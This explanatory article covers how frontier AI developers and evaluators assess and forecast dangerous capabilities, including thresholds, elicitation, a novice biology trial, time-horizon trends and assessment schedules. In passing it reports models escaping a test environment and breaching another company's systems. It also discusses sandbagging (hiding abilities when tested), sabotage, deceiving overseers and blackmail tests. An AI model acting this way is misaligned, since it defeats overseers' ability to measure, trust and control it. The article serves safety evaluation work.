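# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities through repeated assessments of a developer that can change course

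## Dangerous capabilities and how one assessment works

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute substantially to catastrophic harm. The usual examples are helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without human direction, and automating AI research itself. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") systems have been publishing policies under which they test new models for such abilities, and independent evaluators and governments run their own tests. An assessment involves testing a model, comparing the results with a level of ability chosen beforehand, and deciding on precautions. The process is repeated for each new model.

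The assessor is whoever makes the estimate, whether a company's own risk team, an independent evaluator, a government institute or a regulator. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. An assessment cycle is the period from one formal assessment to the next. Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence that a system has not reached the threshold, which is much harder than showing that it has.

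### Which capabilities, and how much of them

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model and what obstacle they face, so an impressive skill isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment helps a lone amateur very little, because he has no centrifuges. A state with nuclear scientists and civilian reactors might get more out of the same explanation.

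METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a nonprofit evaluator's comparison of twelve developers, shows that their policies focus mainly on three threats: biological weapons assistance, cyberoffense and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit set, with two levels for each area. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

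| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
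| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or yields a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

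Sabotage by the AI system itself fits this scheme less well, partly because it depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do, so testing ability alone is not enough. OpenAI put "undermining safeguards", which includes deceiving overseers and planting vulnerabilities in safety code, on a separate list of areas that need more research or that matter mainly because they weaken other protections. However, Google DeepMind has capability levels for misalignment, according to METR's comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control and harmful manipulation.

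Companies also set different thresholds for the same kind of capability. For biology, Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for significant help to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic has since replaced that policy with one built around periodic Risk Reports. Google DeepMind defined its biology threshold in terms of additional expected harm at severe scale. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

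Developers also change their thresholds. In an April 2026 addition to its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a new tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In that breach, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was still using its old labels in November 2026, when it rated a new model for security specialists "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

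### Who does the assessing

AI companies conduct most formal assessments internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both. Outside the companies, METR, which introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, evaluates models independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models and publishes its findings. According to CSIS, the institute reported in 2025 that frontier models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests.

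In the European Union, a regulator has joined them. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month (on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered model security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Office has also sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

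Law now also shapes the companies' own thresholds. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement is small but useful, because a company whose models had passed every tier would have no tier left to forecast.

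### From threat model to decision

The sequence is clearest in biology, and ChatGPT agent is a convenient example. This system can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI released it in July 2025 and published the test results in a system card (the report that accompanies a release).

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. OpenAI's threat model divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from ideation to release, and at the High level its main concern is a novice. The threshold follows from the threat model. Here it is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to that novice, where "counterfactual" means beyond what the tools available in 2021 could have provided. "Meaningful" has no numerical definition.

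Assessors can't test the threshold directly, because that would mean asking amateurs to make a weapon, so they use proxy tests, which resemble the dangerous tasks or require the same skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts these tests by how closely they match the real task. A relative assessment checks only whether the new model scores below an older one that the developer already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for the specific skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people work through a substantial part of the scenario, with and without the model. Tests that give stronger evidence also cost more, so developers run the cheap automated ones on every release and the expensive ones rarely. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance,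 which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed the capability threshold, and uses slower "deep dives" to check those results.

The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance on a test through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what an attacker could extract. It uses the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps) and a "helpful-only" version of the model trained not to refuse. If it planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it would also fine-tune the model on the task, as an attacker could. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain a commitment of this kind.

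A model's raw score is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI modified 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them. Every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model beat the human average of 40%. On a set about tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. Seven biosecurity specialists also spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They judged that it could compress days of research into minutes, but that an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills. They also judged that its mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced user by months.

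These results conflict, and no formula combines them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the tests and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. The framework calls this "holistic judgment". OpenAI then decides on safeguards, and until recently it did so mainly at release. Since the Hugging Face breach, it has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

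### Why tests give a lower bound

A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability, because the tester may have written a poor prompt, withheld a tool or stopped too early. In the assessment of ChatGPT agent, for example, the product's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing the agent on two of its question sets. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and reasoning, and instead answered after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below those of o3, an older OpenAI model, so anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the new system was weaker.

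The asymmetry is easy to write down. Let *c* be the best performance that anyone in the threat model could get from the system without its safeguards, *m* the performance that the assessor measured, and *T* the threshold, all on the same scale. The assessor's attempt is one way of using the system among many, so leaving aside chance and flaws in the test:

*m* ≤ *c*

A measured score *m* at or above *T* therefore establishes that *c* is at or above *T*, but a score below *T* does not by itself establish that *c* is below *T*. To rule the capability out, the assessor must also estimate *g*, the largest gain that better elicitation could plausibly bring, and show that *m* + *g* is still below *T*. That estimate comes from experience with earlier models, experiments that vary the elicitation, or judgement, rather than from the test itself. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of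 elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it repeats the point in the system card. A model that recognises a test and holds back would further widen the gap between *m* and *c*.

The bound applies only to the task in the test, though, and that task is a proxy for the real one. Scores can also be inflated by contamination, as when ChatGPT agent could look up answers online in a test meant to measure reasoning. When OpenAI removed more of this contamination from the protocol questions, o3's result dropped from the 43% in its system card to below the expert median of 42%. Weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is, while a proxy that leaves out the hard parts of the real task makes it look more dangerous than it is. The best evidence on which error is larger in biology comes from putting novices in a laboratory.

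### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest randomized trial of this kind so far. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone, without protocols or instruction, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

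Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences were statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

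Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact. The model estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results suggest a modest benefit, with about an 86% probability that access helps at all, but they are also compatible with no benefit.

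The trial makes a large average effect, above roughly two and a half times per task, unlikely for untrained novices using mid-2025 models. High scores on written tests had led many people to expect more, and subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters surveyed alongside the trial had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. By contrast, CSIS cites another result in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Writing a protocol and carrying it out are evidently different skills, and a proxy test of the writing overstates how much AI helps novices in the lab.

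The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would finish, but only 6.6% did. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Elicitation is an issue here too, because novices were doing it. They had four hours of general training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at. More use was not associated with more success, and Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take skills their participants lacked. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial left out acquiring materials and linking the steps into one project, which would make the real undertaking harder, with or without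 AI. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a worst-case estimate, and by late 2026 the models they tested are more than a year old.

Even a perfectly precise result could not have shown that the system was below OpenAI's threshold for "meaningful" assistance, because the threshold includes no figure. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, so if the true effect were exactly 1.4, it would still be unclear whether that was meaningful.

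### "Cannot rule out, so treat as reached"

OpenAI responded to this difficulty with a rule that it would apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway and activated the corresponding safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same account to Fortune (2025). OpenAI explained that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that each recent gain looked minor, but a series of minor gains could take a model past the threshold without any single test showing when. The company soon repeated this reasoning for GPT-5.

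A simple argument supports the rule. Let *p* be the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss from leaving safeguards off if it has, and *k* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth applying whenever *p* is greater than *k*/*L*. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost, they are worth applying once *p* exceeds 1%. An assessor who has only lower bounds on a strong model's capabilities will rarely be able to bring *p* down to 1%, so waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold would mean acting late.

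Taken literally, the rule would put every capable model above every threshold, because no test can prove that a capability is absent. In practice OpenAI invoked it for models it already considered close to a threshold, so its judgement of closeness decided the classification in place of the threshold. The rule also makes the date of a "High" declaration less useful to forecasters, because it shows only when the company stopped being confident that the model lacked the capability. The capability itself may have arrived earlier or later, or may not have arrived yet.

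The stakes are higher at the Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it confirmed its concern in *Path to Astra*, stating that after gathering more evidence it had found that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The biology classification remains unresolved. The novice trial ran in the same summer as the ChatGPT agent decision, and its result neither confirms the classification nor gives grounds for withdrawing it.

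### What it can do now, and what comes next

Besides establishing what a system can do today, an assessment has to forecast what its successors will be able to do, usually with much less evidence. Tests take weeks, safeguards take longer to build, and the developer keeps working in the meantime, so a finding that the present model is safe is useful only if its successors will not cross the threshold before the next assessment. Assessors base the forecast on trends, such as growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and on easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one.

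This kind of forecast would be hard even if the developer kept to a fixed course, and it is harder because the developer is adaptive. An adaptive developer can change its methods, resources or timing between assessments, for any reason. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and it covers three quite different kinds of conduct.

The most common kind of change is ordinary innovation, in which researchers find a better way to train or run a model and use it without considering the assessor. OpenAI, for example, explained in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often and with less training than before. An assessor tracking training runs would have had less warning of the same gain.

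When a developer changes its behavior in response to rules, the assessment system itself has caused the change. Sometimes that is the purpose of the rules. In OpenAI's account of November 2026, for example, the new safety requirements slow the pace of its releases. A developer might also, lawfully and openly, move effort into areas that the tests cover lightly or schedule a release around a deadline.

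Deliberate concealment means hiding a capability or a change of course from the assessor, for example by submitting a weakened version of a model for testing. Unlike innovation and reactions to rules, which leave old data accurate but less useful for predicting the future, concealment makes the data themselves misleading, including the finding about current capabilities.

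## Forecasting up to the next assessment

The forecast has to cover the time until the next assessment, plus the time the developer needs to install safeguards. Assessors have three main ways to make it. They can extend a trend in measured ability, predict the next model's ability from the resources going into it, or watch for early warning signs. The first assumes a regular pace of improvement, the second a regular return on resources, and the third a regular order in which abilities arrive. A developer that adapts can disturb any of these patterns.

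### Extending a measured trend

The clearest trend comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

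*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. A horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that it can work reliably for four hours. If *b* were 1, the same model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of an hour or less.

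METR repeats the measurement for successive leading models, plots the logarithm of *h* against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives *D*, the number of days the horizon takes to double. If the horizon is now *h*₀, the forecast for *n* days ahead is *h*₀ × 2^(*n*/*D*).

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days in data since 2019, every 131 days in data since 2023 and every 89 days in data since 2024. The three estimates differ only in the start date of the data. Over a year, the slowest of these rates implies 3.6-fold growth and the fastest implies 17-fold growth. The longest series includes models built with methods that developers have since improved on, so it probably understates the current pace. The shortest series contains fewer models, and a few unusually good ones near the end could make its trend too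 steep. The fit alone doesn't show which pace will hold for the next six months.

METR has also corrected its measurements. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut delays the projected crossing of a threshold by 29 days. The same cut at the end of a two-year series would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days. By May 2026 METR had a bigger problem measuring the longest time horizons. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks don't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

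Even a perfect trend line would only predict when models will be able to complete tasks of a given length, and companies don't define their thresholds by task length. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, refers to meaningful help for a novice. Before using the trend, an assessor has to argue that a model that can complete tasks of a given length could also do the dangerous work. That argument is easiest to make for automated AI research, much of which consists of software tasks like METR's. It is hardest for biology, where the trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit in the laboratory from models that did well on written tests.

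### Predicting from effective compute

An assessor who knows the developer's plans can forecast from effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in how efficiently the developer uses it. The assessor tests a series of models, plots their scores against effective compute, and uses the curve to predict the score at the amount planned for the next model. Unlike a trend by date, this forecast takes the developer's plans into account, so it can reflect an unusually large training run before the run begins.

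Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways in which the company's models could reach its threshold for automated AI research. The models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or the rate of progress could double, whether this is observed or expected, with automation as a plausible cause. A doubled rate means two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer that triples both its computation and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year increases its effective compute ninefold. At double that rate, the increase would be 81-fold.

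A testing schedule based on effective compute adjusts automatically when growth speeds up, unlike one based on the calendar. Suppose a developer has to run new tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, tests come due about every 230 days. If growth speeds up to 81-fold a year, they come due about every 115 days. A developer that tests every six months would keep the same interval even though its models were improving twice as fast.

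The weak point is measuring effective compute. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a forecaster must track architecture, data quality, training set-up and other algorithmic changes as well as raw computation. They think this may be feasible, especially if regulators require developers to report these inputs honestly. But they note in a companion paper that some frameworks use "effective compute" for anything that makes models more capable. A definition that broad is not much help to a forecaster, who may have to test the finished model to learn how much effective compute went into it.

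Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can often improve a reasoning model by letting it use more computation on each answer. A forecast based only on training computation would miss that gain. Even an accurate figure for effective compute doesn't show which abilities the next model will have. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that predicting the next model's abilities was "a fun guessing game" until the company had trained it.

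### Watching for precursor capabilities

A precursor capability is an easier ability that assessors expect to appear before the dangerous one. They work out what a future model would need to be able to do before it could cause harm, design tests for those abilities, and stop development or release if a model passes before adequate precautions are in place. If no model passes, they assume the developer can safely continue until the next round of tests.

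Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this procedure:

1. The assessors have considered every route by which the next models could cause harm.
2. Their tests are a good measure of the precursor.
3. The precursor is necessary, so that no model can acquire the dangerous capability without it.
4. The assessors have brought out the model's full ability on the precursor tests.
5. The gap in computation between the precursor and the dangerous capability is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
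6. The assessors are tracking everything that makes models more capable.
7. They can turn all of this into accurate forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that some capabilities will probably come before others, such as writing basic programs before writing complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody understands how capabilities arise well enough to show rigorously that a precursor must come before a dangerous capability, or to predict how large the gap between them will be. Assessors could earn some trust through a record of accurate forecasts, but no such record existed in 2024, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before dangerous capabilities arrive.

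*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways the procedure can fail. One is that the gap is shorter than expected and the assessments are too far apart to catch it. To estimate the chance of catching it, let *G* be the length of the gap in days, *T* the interval between assessments and *L* the time needed to install safeguards. If the precursor appears at a random moment between two assessments, the chance that an assessment falls inside the gap is *G*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. The chance that the safeguards are also ready in time is (*G* − *L*)/*T*, limited to between 0 and 1.

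Take a gap of 120 days, assessments every 180 days and safeguards that need 90 days. The assessors have a two in three chance of seeing the precursor before the dangerous capability arrives, but only a one in six chance of having safeguards ready. With assessments every 30 days, they would always be ready. (This assumes that the tests work perfectly, so real odds would be worse.)

Forecasting can also fail because there is no warning period: the dangerous capability arrives together with the precursor or without it. More frequent testing can't fix this. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a common cause could produce both abilities at once, and better elicitation is one plausible cause. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory error. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71%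 on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Such a jump needs no new training run, and it could take a model past both the precursor and the dangerous capability between two assessments.

A missed warning is less serious if the danger is misuse, because the developer can still find the capability in a thorough test of the finished model and decide not to release it, provided that nobody has stolen the weights. But if the danger is that the system itself acts against its developer's intentions, a test after training may be too late, since training the model and using it internally could already have caused harm.

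Work in 2025 and 2026 has partly solved the problem of timing. Assessors can now use measured doubling times to set the interval between assessments in proportion to the pace of progress. Researchers have made much less progress in showing that precursors are necessary. The novice trial fits the expected order, in which skill on paper comes before practical benefit, but it doesn't indicate how long the gap between them will last. Astra's case suggests that a warning can leave very little time, since OpenAI's judgement moved from "cannot rule out" to confirmation in less than four weeks.

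Magic, which builds coding models, chose a precursor that anyone could check, a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench. The best public model at the time scored 48.8% on this public set of programming problems. If Magic's models pass 50%, the company must set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests before continuing substantial development. Stelling and colleagues credit Magic for using a number, but object that the choice looks arbitrary because Magic doesn't connect it to any route to harm.

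Anthropic has become less specific, and says it can't describe in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

Barnett and Thiergart set a demanding standard, but a precursor that usually appears before the dangerous capability is still worth watching for, because seeing it is a good reason to prepare. Its absence is much weaker evidence and, without further support, can't justify ruling out the dangerous capability for the whole next cycle.

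### How large the safety margin has to be

Because models improve between assessments, a sensible assessor sets an alert below the threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin. If ability grows at a steady exponential rate, the margin can be calculated from the interval *T* between assessments, the time *L* for safeguards and the doubling time *D*.

Let *H* be the threshold and *A* the alert level, both measured as time horizons. The worst case is a model that scores just below *A* on the day of an assessment. Nobody reacts, and the developer carries on. The next assessment comes *T* days later and finds that the developer's models have passed the alert, and the safeguards then take another *L* days. Growing from *A* to *H* takes *D* × log₂(*H*/*A*) days, and this has to be at least *T* + *L*. The highest alert level that satisfies the condition is:

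*A* = *H* / 2^((*T* + *L*)/*D*)

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours (which no company has adopted), assessments come every 180 days, and safeguards take 90 days to install. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it can double about three times in the combined 270 days, so the alert has to be set at about 4.9 hours. If it doubles every 196.5 days, the alert can be set at about 15.4 hours. The table adds METR's middle estimate of the doubling time and two shorter intervals between assessments, with the same threshold and installation time.

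| Doubling time | Alert with assessments every 30 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15.7 hours | 9.8 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 131 days | 21.2 hours | 15.4 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 196.5 days | 26.2 hours | 21.2 hours | 15.4 hours |

More frequent assessments can make up for faster progress. Monthly assessments at the fastest pace allow about the same alert level as half-yearly assessments at the slowest. But the benefit is limited because safeguards still take time to prepare. With an 89-day doubling time and 90 days of preparation, even continuous testing would require an alert at about half the threshold. Preparing safeguards in advance shortens *L*, which raises the alert level as much as shortening *T* by the same number of days.

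Where the threshold marks a risk of mass harm, it is worse to underestimate the pace of growth than to overestimate it. Suppose the assessor relies on the slow trend and sets the alert at 15.4 hours, but the horizon is really doubling every 89 days. A model just below the alert would then reach 40 hours in 122 days, which is 58 days before the next assessment and 148 days before the safeguards are ready. If the assessor instead sets the alert at 4.9 hours and the true doubling time is 196.5 days, the safeguards would be ready at least 326 days early, which may be expensive but is safer than having them late. An assessor with no strong reason to choose between the two trends should use the faster one.

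The formula also sets alert levels too high. It treats the measured horizon as the model's true horizon, although the measurement is only a lower bound. If better elicitation could double the horizon, the alert level has to be halved, to about 2.4 hours on the fast trend and 7.7 hours on the slow one. Several alert levels in the table, and the threshold itself, are above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so an assessor using METR's current tasks couldn't tell when a model had reached them.

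The formula also treats the doubling time as constant for the whole cycle. If the rate of progress doubled, *D* would fall from 196.5 days to about 98, and the correct alert in the half-yearly example would drop from 15.4 hours to about 6. An ordinary research advance could have that effect without the developer hiding anything. If the advance came just after an assessment, the alert would stay too high until someone noticed the faster progress. Anthropic watches automated research closely for a related reason. It says such research could speed up progress enough for all the other threats to develop very quickly.

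### When the next assessment is due

The margin protects people only if the next assessment takes place within *T* days, and companies' frameworks differ on what triggers one. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, was unusually precise. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It added a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's later example, effective compute takes 67 days to grow from four to six times its level at the last tests. At 81-fold annual growth, it takes 34 days.

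By 2025, Anthropic had dropped the numerical buffer and required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. In its July 2026 policy, it commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so the next report may come as much as seven months after that date. In seven months the time horizon would roughly double on the slow trend and grow fivefold on the fast one.

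Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. In the second case, it must publish within 30 days of making that determination, however long the determination took.

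Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to the formula. It sets "alert thresholds" on its early-warning tests to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. It may test more often or move the thresholds if progress suggests that its safety buffer has become inadequate, but it doesn't disclose the size of that buffer and has no fixed schedule for assessments. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions only if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

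OpenAI's first framework, a test version from 2023, called for evaluations each time effective compute doubled. Its 2025 framework ties evaluations mainly to releases. Even with the newer review before internal use, a model could pass a capability threshold during a long training run well before anyone checks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) combines several kinds of trigger for assessment. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter tests at points they define themselves, for instance by time, training computation or stage of development. For their most capable models, they also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

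| Framework | What makes an assessment or report due | Longest fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or the calendar | Three months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or accumulated elicitation gains | Six months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The calendar, a notable release, or an internal model judged to pose greater risks | Six months |
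| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A first external release, or a later version with meaningful gains | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Mainly releases | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Entry to the market, trigger points chosen by the signatory, and the calendar | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve companies on how often they commit to repeating their evaluations. For full marks, a company had to use both a time interval and a measure of scaling, and explain its choice. Anthropic received 100% for its 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Naver, a South Korean company, received 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft, which re-evaluates models at least every six months, received 75%, and G42 and Magic received 50% each. Google DeepMind received 10%, and the remaining six, including OpenAI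 and Meta, received 0%. The grades cover only written commitments, so a company with a low score may test more often than it has committed to. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

Google DeepMind scored low, although its alert thresholds resemble a safety margin more than any other company's do. Stelling and colleagues object that its assessments depend on someone noticing a jump in capability, and that by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. A company that waits for a visible jump has no fixed *T* to put in the formula, so nobody can work out whether its alert threshold is low enough. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models has the same weakness, although the regular Risk Reports limit the damage.

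A fixed interval solves only part of the problem, since the time horizon can quadruple in six months on the fast trend. The EU Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier and to include an appropriate safety margin for later improvements in capability. But it doesn't prescribe a doubling time or a size for the margin. Two signatories with the same threshold and schedule could set their alerts a factor of three apart and each justify the choice with METR's data.

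## Carrying conclusions from one assessment to the next

Even when an assessment comes on time, the assessor usually reuses the previous threat model and threshold, some of the test results and a description of the safeguards. Sometimes it reuses a whole verdict, because it argued earlier that the verdict would also cover later models of a stated kind. An inherited claim is a statement in a new assessment that rests on an earlier assessment and that nobody has retested.

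Claims carried over from earlier assessments go out of date for different reasons. A test result describes one model and one attempt at elicitation, so it may not hold for a new model or a better prompt. A threat model becomes incomplete when people start using the system in new ways. A statement about safeguards may stop being true when engineers change the software, or may never have been true. When a company redefines a threshold, the old verdict doesn't become false, but it applies only to the old definition.

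Anthropic's series of risk reports is the most detailed public record of this process. Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Early in 2026 it wrote a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also covered automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the series.

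| Report | Main models | Risk from sabotage or misalignment | Risk from automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4, extended to Opus 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Not rated |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | Low |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), by a security commentator, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low". Anthropic's own February table lists it as "very low", so the rating rose.

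### The case for reuse

Repeating every assessment, including ones as large as the novice trial, for every release would be too expensive. For a model built from the same base as Opus 4, by similar methods and at a similar scale, Anthropic suggested it might repeat only four parts of the original work: an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a blackmail test, a review of the training data and a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena. That would leave more time to look for new dangers.

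Earlier models also provide evidence that tests of the new model cannot. In the pilot, Anthropic considered whether Opus 4 might be hiding its abilities. Reliability had improved gradually over several generations, and Opus 4 fitted the trend. For the trend to be fake, models would have had to jump from real unreliability to high reliability, and become both able and inclined to hide it, without Anthropic noticing any stage in between. METR accepted the overall verdict in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) but was less sure about hidden abilities. It thought a misaligned model might have good reason to look weak while it waited for a better opportunity.

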